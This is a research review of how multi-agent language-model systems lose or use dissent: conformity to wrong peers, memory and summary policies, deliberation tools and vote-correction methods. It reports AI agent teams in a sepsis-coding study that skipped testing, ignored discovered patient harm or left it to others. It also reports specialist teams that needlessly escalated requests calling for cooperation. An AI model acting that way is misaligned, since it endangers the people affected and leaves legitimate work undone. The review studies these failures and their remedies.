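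Reasoning can persuade an agent even when it is unsound. In a separate test on cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, the agent adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it came without an explanation and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible one. For the group as a whole, exchanging reasoning produced the same majority accuracy as asking the agents to reconsider alone, 77.35%, but used 57% more tokens.

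GPT-4o dates from 2024, and other models behave differently. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. If the system keeps only final answers, a later reader can't see the objection or the argument that answered it, even when the change of mind was justified.

### Reading a premise that the agent no longer states

One way to look for dissent behind an agent's public answer is to ask it in private. *Silent Dissent* describes a more direct method, inspecting the model's internal state at the moment it yields. The test questions take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first identify the country as Spain. The researchers call Spain the "bridge", and nobody in the conversation mentions it. The agent answers alone, then three scripted peers all give the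 same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again.

The researchers first tried to read the agent's preferred answer from its internal state, but the method failed a basic check. It never ranked the agent's own answer first in 1,000 cases where a coordinator had told agents which answer to report. The researchers then looked for the bridge instead, using a technique called the Jacobian lens. It takes the numbers inside an intermediate layer and estimates which words they make the model likely to produce later. The score is how often the bridge appears among the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated control does, so zero means the bridge is no more visible than the control.

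The scores below are for agents that gave in to their peers. In the last two columns, the agent could not see its own earlier answer.

| Model | Gave in | Bridge score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

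The bridge was clearly readable in three of the four models, and in Llama only when the earlier answer was hidden. Hiding the earlier answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, so a developer can change how much dissent survives by choosing whether agents see their previous answers.

A high score doesn't show that the agent still believes its earlier answer, because the model can work out the bridge again without seeing that answer. The bridge also doesn't always influence the answer. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards the bridge, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge, but the same push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A low score is hard to interpret too, because scores also fell to almost zero in three models when a coordinator dictated the answer.

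Reading models' internal states can't yet recover lost votes either. When copies of each model debated freely, a first-round vote based on those states was no more accurate than one based on what they said.

### Following a majority without any reason

Agents join majorities even when there is no right answer. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, August 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, one agent sees a list of the others' current opinions and chooses again. It has no memory of earlier steps and is not told to agree.

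If m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, the chance that an agent chooses the first is roughly

P(m) = ½(tanh(βm) + 1).

Physicists use the same formula for atoms that align with their neighbours in a magnet. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly an agent follows the others. In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, m is 0.2 (the majority's lead of 10 divided by 50). An agent with β = 0 then picks either side with equal probability, one with β = 1 joins the majority 60% of the time, and one with β = 3.75 does so 82% of the time. At β = 3.75, a lone dissenter among 50 keeps its opinion less than once in a thousand updates.

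For most models, the majority force weakens as the group grows, until agreement becomes practically impossible. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The stronger models could agree in larger groups, but all of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and the figures for today's models may be quite different. City St George's, a London university, reports on another 2026 experiment, in which the group size at which agents' behaviour changed depended on both the model and the decision.

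No useful information is lost when agents follow the majority in this experiment, because none of them has any. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies with more at stake. In one, models that always judged simple images correctly on their own began to give wrong answers when told that a group had given those answers. They yielded more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" and "chatbots". In the other, a few agents programmed never to change their opinion turned a population of 50 against positions its members would normally favour, and the population did not turn back after the researchers removed those agents. This resembles the situation above c*, where a group can remain stuck on a wrong answer because each agent sees the others giving it.

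### Problems that nobody raises

An objection may also be missing because nobody looked for the problem. Social psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for one another to handle. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

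The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which one to relax.

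With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap doesn't consistently grow or shrink as models become more capable.

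A model that read the transcripts found that Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. Agents on teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Each coder was responsible for one module, and developers usually want an agent to stay within its assignment.

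Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This statistical adjustment doesn't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. On the news recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

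The coders' silence wasn't only due to a lack of communication. They couldn't message one another in the basic setup, but adding a group chat helped only some teams. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either. Teams did best when the manager both wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these changes raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the basic team. The lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone 15, though the specification hardly affected whether agents tested the program. Similarly, a compliance panel should probably make its security reviewer responsible for the whole system, so that someone checks the gaps between agents' assignments.

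### Honesty instructions and assigned dissenters

Mansuri and colleagues tested an honesty instruction, telling agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". It reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion, while an instruction to value cohesion had the opposite effect. The choice of instruction affected withholding about as much as the choice of benchmark did. But honesty can't achieve much more than forcing c to 0, which made every agent's private answer public and helped only gpt-4o-mini. Models whose public and private answers already match need a different remedy.

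Telling agents to think independently also stops useful corrections. Hao and colleagues gave such a prompt to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. In another test, the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were right but likely to yield, and the prompt then raised their accuracy by 14.6 points. Real systems don't have an answer key, so they would need another way to identify which agents to protect.

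Another approach is to give one agent the job of disagreeing. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, designed a "Catfish Agent" for teams of models that answer medical questions. It targets silent agreement, the researchers' term for reaching an answer without real discussion. The agent challenges weak reasoning and premature agreement, more forcefully when the others agree quickly and uncritically.

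Silent agreement was common in two existing systems, but its link to errors is weaker than its share of wrong answers implies. In MedAgents, it occurred in 61.9% of wrong answers on one set of hard questions and in 64.0% of all questions in that set, so it was no more frequent among the errors than elsewhere. In MDAgents, the corresponding figures were 68.1% and 61.0%, which suggests a connection.

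The better evidence compares the same team with and without the Catfish Agent. With GPT-4o, accuracy on the hard questions was 36% without the agent and 50% with it. An assigned dissenter with a neutral tone reached 45%, so most of the gain came from having a challenger at all. Among questions of intermediate difficulty, adding the agent cut the share that ended in silent agreement from 61.8% to 17.1%. Those percentages rest on about 35 questions per setup, and the questions counted as intermediate varied between setups, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The Catfish Agent also writes its own objections, so if the security reviewer has dropped the point about encryption, the team will hear it only if the agent happens to find the same gap.

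## What happens to objections when a model summarises the discussion?

A system can leave an agent's objection out of the final write-up even if the agent stood by it to the end. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three medical agents that judge whether the ventricles on a scan are enlarged. The radiology agent correctly answers yes, and the other two answer no. The system counts the answers and reports normal ventricles without checking the image again. The discussion history still contains the radiology agent's observation, but whoever acts next often gets only a summary.

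### Fitting a discussion into a short memory

Imel and colleagues, whose deciding model works from notes on a group discussion, tested what those notes, called the memory, should contain. The model also sees the question and the options, but not the discussion itself. The researchers scripted the agents to state every fact they held, so if a fact is missing, the memory dropped it. In the main comparison, the memory had room for about 60% of the text of all the facts. There were five policies for filling it:

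| Policy | What goes into the memory |
|---|---|
| Rarest first | The facts that the fewest agents stated |
| First mention | The facts that came up earliest |
| Relevance first | Facts that a model judges relevant to the decision criteria, starting with the rarest |
| Random | Facts in random order |
| Evidence summary | A model's own summary, with instructions to keep every piece of evidence, any uncertainty and any disagreement |

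All the policies except the evidence summary copy whole facts until the memory is full.

On HiddenBench, the hidden profile benchmark, whether evidence from a single agent survived depended largely on the policy. With Qwen2.5-7B, first mention kept 86% of the facts that all agents shared but only 26% of those that one agent held, because the first speaker had already stated all the shared ones. Random selection kept 58% of the shared facts and 52% of the single-agent facts, and rarest first kept 12% and 98%. The deciding model was right 22% of the time with first mention, 42% with random selection, 51% with the evidence summary and 88% with rarest first. The summary has no retention figure because the researchers counted only word-for-word copies.

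In HiddenBench the shared facts point to a wrong option, so a policy that drops them and keeps whatever few agents said will always look good. Imel and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CrossProfile, with 60 decisions. Each has four agents, three options and twelve facts. Five facts support the best option, two of them by counting against its main rival. Three "decoys" are true but favour the rival, and four facts are irrelevant. Each of these three groups is either known to all the agents or divided among them so that only one agent knows each fact, which gives eight versions of every decision.

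The table shows how often the deciding model chose the best option, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last two columns, each irrelevant fact has one holder.

| Memory | All eight versions | Support held by one agent each, decoys shared | Support shared, decoys held by one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 64% / 63% | 97% / 97% | 22% / 18% |
| First mention | 61% / 62% | 26% / 31% | 96% / 96% |
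| Relevance first | 73% / 75% | 74% / 77% | 67% / 78% |
| Random | 65% / 63% | 54% / 62% | 76% / 72% |
| Evidence summary | 72% / 59% | 56% / 51% | 91% / 71% |
| All facts | 73% / 73% | 54% / 56% | 91% / 85% |
| No notes | 42% / 31% | 42% / 31% | 42% / 31% |

Overall, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing facts at random. It improved decisions when the lone agents had the useful evidence and made them much worse when those agents had the misleading evidence. Accuracy depended on the balance of the facts in the memory. The deciding model was right 76% of the time when the surviving facts favoured the best option by two, and 10% to 14% of the time when they favoured a wrong option by two.

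The summary with instructions to keep evidence and disagreement had mixed results. With Qwen it did almost as well as a complete list of facts, but with Llama it did worse than random selection. When the useful evidence came from single agents, both models were right only about half the time using the summary, and the complete list did no better, partly because the deciding model favoured facts with many names attached. The study doesn't include an ordinary summary without the instructions, so it can't show whether they helped. Its summary results also come from only two small models, both released in 2024.

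Relevance first had the best average, but its filter was more likely to miss relevant facts against an option than relevant facts for one. Qwen's filter recognised 77% of the relevant facts for an option and only 48% of those against, while Llama's recognised 95% and 71%. A supplier's spotless safety record was therefore more likely to reach the memory than its slow repairs. This may be a weakness of small models, since the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognised 99% of relevant facts overall.

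When the agents talked freely, they mentioned too few private facts for the choice of memory policy to make a detectable difference. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussions, agents stated only about 2% of these facts in full. Telling agents to state their evidence before recommending an option raised Llama's accuracy with the full transcript by 31 points but had no detectable effect on Qwen. It also made the memory policy matter again for Llama, which was right 57% of the time with rarest first, 53% with the evidence summary and 23% with first mention.

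### The Habermas Machine

Summaries of human discussions raise an extra problem, since the participants may have no right answer to find and may care whether the text includes their view. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented in the journal *Science*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

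1. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model turns the opinions into many candidate "group statements".
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects any candidate that beats every other one head to head.
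5. The members rank several statements produced in this way, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank those too.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants in three other groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, revisions did better when the machine was given the critiques than when it wasn't, so the objections improved the text.

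The researchers measured the minority's influence by using a text encoder, which represents a text as a list of numbers, to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in a statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their size, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques.

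That is decent evidence that the machine doesn't simply ignore the minority. But a text's position on this line is a rough measure, which accounts for 41% of the variation in members' own ratings of the issue. It also can't show whether the statement contains an objection. Suppose one member opposes votes at 16 because schools teach too little about politics. A revised statement that supports the change "with better civic education" is closer to that member's view, but a reader wouldn't know that anyone was opposed. Outside raters who compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators found no statistical difference in how well the two included the minority view.

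The process also left less disagreement to record. Among groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions didn't converge in this way.

### Objections to a single statement

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) dispute the choice of voting rule. They point out that the minority's weight of 0.36 is an average across experiments, and that the Schulze method does not guarantee a minority any weight in a particular discussion. For example, if seven of ten people rank statement A first among 20 candidates and the other three rank it last, A beats every other statement by seven to three and wins.

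One proposed rule gives each group a veto in proportion to its size, based on an older idea called the proportional veto core. A group with 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of other statements to it and that set contains more than 70% of the candidates. The three opponents of A prefer all 19 other candidates, or 95%, so they can block it. At least one statement always remains unblocked. In tests with preferences that ChatGPT generated for fictional people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups could have blocked. A veto protects the three from the statement they like least, but the system still returns a single statement, which doesn't have to mention what they objected to.

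A fair vote also depends on the earlier steps. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original machine had no special mechanism for making its candidate statements diverse. If none of the candidates contains an objection, no voting rule can select one that does. The reward model may also misjudge the preferences of some members, such as those who write in non-standard English. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions so that members can correct them.

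They also warn that in large groups, a system that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. One possible solution is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, write a statement for each table, and then merge the statements in stages. Readers could trace lost objections more easily by inspecting the text at every stage, but each merge could also lose more of them.

Other critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for it may undermine deliberation. The original *Science* paper offers a partial answer. A group statement can describe a range of opinions, and members may endorse it as the result of a fair process even if they still disagree.

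### Measuring what summaries leave out

The largest recent test supports the concern about minority views, although the measured effect is fairly small. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces a benchmark with 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and compares 18 models as summarisers. The researchers trained a smaller model on 4,500 sets of human judgments to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents each opinion.

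For the test of minority coverage, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined the minority in two ways:

| Who counts as the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who say that most Americans disagree with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions whose content is unusual, according to a text encoder | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

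Each gap is the average score of all other opinions minus the minority's average. When the researchers picked groups of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group sizes doesn't explain the result. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1 on this measure.

The two definitions pick out groups that overlap by less than 10%. Some people who saw themselves as a minority had written hesitant but common opinions, such as that they needed more data on tariffs. Their scores may be low because their opinions were vague. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. An average gap also can't show whether the summaries blurred every minority opinion slightly or left a few out completely.

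*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible remedy on film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. The usual approach gives a model all the reviews and has it reconcile them as it writes. The alternative first reduces each review to a list of verdicts, such as "script: negative". A formal procedure then finds the overall set of verdicts that conflicts least with the reviews, before a model writes the summary.

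Another model, GPT-4.1, rated from 1 to 10 how clearly each summary showed the disagreements. One small Llama model scored 1.18 when it summarised the reviews directly and 6.42 when it worked from merged verdicts. GPT-5 scored 6.66 from the reviews and 5.35 from merged verdicts, so merging the verdicts first seems to help weak models and may hurt strong ones. The researchers themselves read summaries for 50 films and saw broadly the same pattern. But a verdict such as "script: negative" leaves out why the critic disliked the script, so this method discards the reason before the model starts writing.

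*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) points out that a summary can turn a speaker's opposition into support and still score well on standard automatic measures if the rest of the content is accurate.

### Returning several statements

A system can report a discussion as a small set of representative statements instead of combining every view into one text. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) lists this option alongside rankings, maps of opinion clusters and texts like those of the Habermas Machine. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing such a set, called a slate, with a guarantee of proportional representation.

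The method uses a language model to write statements and predict how much each person would agree with them. It looks for a statement that a large enough group would rate highly, assigns the statement to that group, and repeats this with everyone else. With n people and k statements, each statement represents about n/k people.

The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, applies to any group of at least n/k people. If some statement would satisfy every member to a certain degree, at least one member must be assigned a statement that satisfies that person to the same degree. The comparison covers every statement that someone could write, including ones that no participant proposed.

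Suppose 20 people discuss a bus lane and the slate has four statements, one for every five people. Twelve people support the lane, five object that it will block deliveries, and three think it is dangerous for cyclists. The five could all give top marks to a statement about deliveries, so the slate must contain a statement to which at least one of them gives top marks. The delivery objection will probably appear. The three who worry about cyclists are too few for this guarantee to cover, so the slate may omit their objection. With seven statements, the threshold falls from five people to 20/7, or about 2.9, and the guarantee covers them too.

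Fish and colleagues tried this with 100 US residents' opinions on abortion policy and produced five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts people's views perfectly, which no model does.

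Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, proved a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so each group gets space in proportion to its size. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would make the opinions look equally common. With a limit of 100 words, their rule gives 90 words to the majority opinion and 10 to the minority opinion.

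A word limit can protect a lone objector in a small group better than a fixed number of statements can. If the number of statements is fixed, the security reviewer on the five-agent compliance panel is guaranteed a place only if the slate has five statements, one for each agent, which would barely condense the discussion. If the limit is 100 words, the reviewer is entitled to 20 of them. The objection "no evidence in the file that the system encrypts data" takes ten, which leaves ten for a reopen condition. In a group of 1,000 with the same limit, it takes 100 people to claim a ten-word statement.

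A slate can still leave out much of what makes an objection useful. It doesn't name the objectors or link an objection to the claim it disputes, and a statement of a general viewpoint may omit the specific evidence behind it. The space a view gets in the slate also depends only on how many people share it, so one person who has found a fact that should change the decision gets no more space than anyone else.

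## Can a minority view correct a wrong majority?

A fact that only one member has found matters most when everyone else is wrong. If a system could recognise those cases, keeping dissent would make its decisions more accurate. Several research groups have tried to recognise them since 2025, and their methods are usually a few percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

The methods target majority failures, cases in which the majority answer is wrong and at least one minority member has the right one. A majority vote scores zero on these because it always returns the majority's answer. But a high score on them proves little by itself. With three agents, a rule that always sides with the lone dissenter would score 100% on majority failures but would also overturn every correct two-to-one majority.

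### How many errors a better choice could fix

A method that only chooses among the agents' answers can't improve on majority vote by more than the share of questions that are majority failures. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this share on two sets of factual questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured it on competition mathematics, using 16 answers sampled from the same model. The table adds two sources from earlier sections and counts the most common answer as the majority's.

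| Test | Majority right | Majority failure | Nobody right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Minority Sentinel*: six benchmarks, three agents | 74.3% | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Yang and colleagues: MuSiQue, three agents | 29.8% | 11.9% | 58.3% |
| Yang and colleagues: TriviaQA, three agents | 59.9% | 9.6% | 30.6% |
| Ma and Zhang: mathematics, 16 answers | 78.4% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*: 15 models | 84.3% | 14.1% | 1.6% |

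Such methods could therefore gain at most around ten points in most of these tests. On MuSiQue, no such method could have corrected 83% of the majority's errors, because none of the three agents had the right answer.

Some correct minority answers are also lucky guesses. If fifteen agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right almost 99% of the time, but nothing in their reasoning would show which of them to trust.

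### Comparing evidence where the reasoning splits

Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor, a system that replaces the final vote with a comparison of the agents' reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to their answers. In one of their examples, the problem is how many pizzas to buy for six friends who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the answer is three of each.

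The program cuts each trace into short steps, each containing one calculation, claim or inference. It then builds a "reasoning tree" by adding the traces one at a time from a common starting point. It uses a text encoder to compare each new step with the steps that already come next in the tree. If the closest one is similar enough, the program merges the two. Otherwise, it starts a new branch. It also records which agents took each branch. Agents that make the same argument in different words should end up on the same branch.

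Any point where the tree splits is a "critical divergence point". In the pizza problem, one agent adds the six and four slices together, although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counts a seventh eater who isn't in the problem. At each split, a language model called the auditor is given the shared steps before it and the next few steps on every branch. The auditor checks each branch for errors in fact, arithmetic and logic, broken constraints and unsupported assumptions, and also favours concise reasoning. It picks a branch, and the program follows it to the next split, repeating the process until it reaches an answer. The program can also keep several plausible branches open, in case an early choice was wrong, and have the auditor compare their final answers.

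The auditor also receives the number of agents supporting each branch, so it may simply favour the popular one. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues use questions with known answers to train it on pairs of branches, teaching it to prefer the branch that leads to the right answer over one that leads to a wrong answer. The majority is right in some pairs and wrong in others, and the order of the branches is shuffled, so the auditor cannot rely on head count or position to identify the right branch.

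AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting across four multi-agent frameworks and four benchmarks. The next table splits the results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AMC (competition problems) by whether the majority was right.

| Questions | Majority vote | A model judges the answers | A model solves the problem again | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
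| GSM8K, majority right | 100% | 89.60% | 76.87% | 97.28% |
| GSM8K, majority failure | 0% | 6.70% | 34.65% | 65.35% |
| AMC, majority right | 100% | 83.33% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
| AMC, majority failure | 0% | 72.73% | 3.64% | 81.82% |

The GSM8K results are impressive, especially since the ordinary judge corrected few wrong majorities and overturned about a tenth of the right ones. The AMC results deserve less weight because Yang and colleagues don't say how many questions each row covers, and AgentAuditor's scores there could come from as few as 11 of 12 questions and 9 of 11.

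The models were also small and old: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B, and Qwen2.5 7B, all released in 2024. With Qwen2.5 7B, majority voting already solved at least 92% of GSM8K, and AgentAuditor added only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

It gained more on factual questions: 4.4 points on MuSiQue and 3.5 on TriviaQA, a little over a third of the ceiling on each. But most of its interventions didn't help. The published rates imply that for every 100 MuSiQue questions on which the agents disagreed, the auditor overturned about 50 majorities. About 13 of those changes corrected an error, about 6 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

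### Rescued and spoiled majorities

If a method rescues R wrong majorities and spoils D right ones among N questions, accuracy changes by

(R − D)/N.

Suppose a panel answers 1,000 questions. The majority is right on 840, only a minority is right on 100, and nobody is right on the other 60. An auditor with AgentAuditor's GSM8K rates would correct about 65 of the 100 majority failures and replace about 23 of the 840 correct majority answers (2.72%) with wrong ones. The panel would then get about 42 more questions right, raising accuracy by 4.2 percentage points.

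Suppose better agents raise the number of right majorities to 950 and leave only 30 failures. The same auditor corrects about 20 of the failures but overturns about 26 of the right majorities, so accuracy falls by 0.6 points. At these rates, the auditor helps only if there is at least one majority failure for every 24 right majorities. A stronger auditor would have better rates, and AgentAuditor's measured gains stayed above zero with the stronger agents. Still, a method must be more selective about overturning majorities as they become more reliable.

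### Judging the debate by how the agents behaved

In *Minority Sentinel*, three agents (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answer separately and then debate for two rounds. If they end up split two to one, a small statistical model estimates the probability that the lone agent is right. The system overturns the majority only if this probability exceeds a threshold.

The estimate rests on 22 signals:

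- Ten describe the debate itself, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether each side introduced new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the agents gave before and after the debate.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which grades the reasoning without knowing the right answer. It notes, for instance, whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic and how many agents switched sides without giving a substantive reason.

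The endorsement counts were the most used signals. When the minority's reasoning received almost as much support as the majority's, the majority was less trustworthy.

Of the 1,754 debates, 686 ended in a split. The table shows what different rules did with them.

| Rule | Wrong majorities rescued (of 175) | Right majorities spoiled (of 511) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
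| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| *Minority Sentinel* | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

*Minority Sentinel* overturned fewer than 2% of the correct majorities, but it corrected only 39 of the 175 wrong ones. The GPT-4o judge corrected almost twice as many wrong majorities but still made the system worse overall.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the largest gain was 1.1 points. The results also varied by subject, with 11 rescues and no mistakes on GSM8K but three rescues and two mistakes on a set of common-sense questions.

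The count of 511 right majorities is doubtful too. Together with the overall accuracy, it implies that unanimous debates were right 74% of the time, no more often than split ones. Some of the 511 may be splits in which both sides were wrong, and overturning those does no harm.

A system can also give too much weight to a single dissenting view, as some models did in *DiscernBench*. Its teams of three specialists, whose views a final agent combined, unnecessarily escalated 28.27% of the requests that called for cooperation or refusal, compared with 3.79% for a single agent. The teams were also less accurate overall (55.5% against 59.1%). All three specialists were assigned to look for risks, so other teams may be less cautious.

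Whatever the rule, it can use a minority view only if one remains. In Shu's panel of seven code judges, two-thirds of the wrong verdicts drew dissent before the judges saw one another's views. After three rounds of debate, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Adding agents doesn't solve this. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that teams of seven made fewer reasoning errors than teams of three but suppressed correct minority answers more often, with no significant drop in failures overall. A developer who wants to use dissent to catch errors should therefore save each agent's answer before discussion begins.

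### Using a better model instead

Correcting a wrong vote may not be worth the effort if a better model would have been right in the first place. Ma and Zhang tested this on 150 competition problems. They started with a vote among 16 answers from one model, then collected eight more attempts and overturned the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. The new attempts came from the same model, from programs it wrote to compute the answer, or from another model.

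More reasoning by the same model rarely overturned the original vote. When that vote was wrong, the new attempts mostly disagreed with one another. Programs did better, correcting 2.59 wrong votes per 100 questions at a threshold of six out of eight, without making any correct vote wrong. Running a program can expose an arithmetic mistake that another round of reasoning would repeat, although Ma and Zhang didn't isolate execution as the cause of the improvement.

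A more accurate helper model rescued the most votes, up to 9 per 100 questions. But none of Ma and Zhang's combinations clearly beat the stronger model in the pair. Qwen3-30B raised the accuracy of a weaker 8-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 83.6%, while a vote among the same eight Qwen3-30B answers, without the weaker model, reached 84.0%. These results are the best evidence against keeping a weak panel in the hope that its dissenters will correct it.

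A model can also learn to combine answers. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model called AggLM to read eight solutions and write a final one, rewarding it only when its final answer was right. On one set of competition problems, AggLM was right 50.0% of the time, against 45.9% for a majority vote. Training it only on problems where the majority was wrong reduced this to 46.1%, barely better than no training. It did best when trained on a mixture of problems where the majority was wrong and problems where it was right. This fits the idea that the net gain is the number of wrong majorities corrected minus the number of right ones overturned. AggLM can also write an answer that none of the eight solutions contains, so its gains don't all come from minority views.

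Counting votes can also work well. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was the best way to choose among 12 solutions from one strong model, on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. The paper attributes this to the models making different mistakes. By contrast, the mistakes largely coincided in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

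### From disagreement to a confidence estimate

A system can also leave the majority's answer in place and use the dissent to estimate how far to trust it. The simplest estimate is the vote share, which gives every three-to-two decision 60% confidence, whatever the dissenters' reasons. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, has a model read the arguments and score the disagreement on six points:

- how far the two sides rely on the same evidence
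- how much new information the minority brings
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the sides part ways early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then combines these scores with the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority is right.

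Jiang tested DiscoUQ on 2,750 questions with five agents, all running Qwen3.5-27B in different roles. A common measure of confidence estimates is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, while the vote share scored 0.770 and DiscoUQ scored 0.802. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.084 to 0.036.

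Most of the reduction in the gap probably comes from fitting the formula to questions with known answers, which the plain vote share doesn't do. Jiang's second version ignores the content of the arguments and measures only how far apart the texts are. It ranked answers hardly better than the vote share (0.773), yet it reduced the gap to 0.040.

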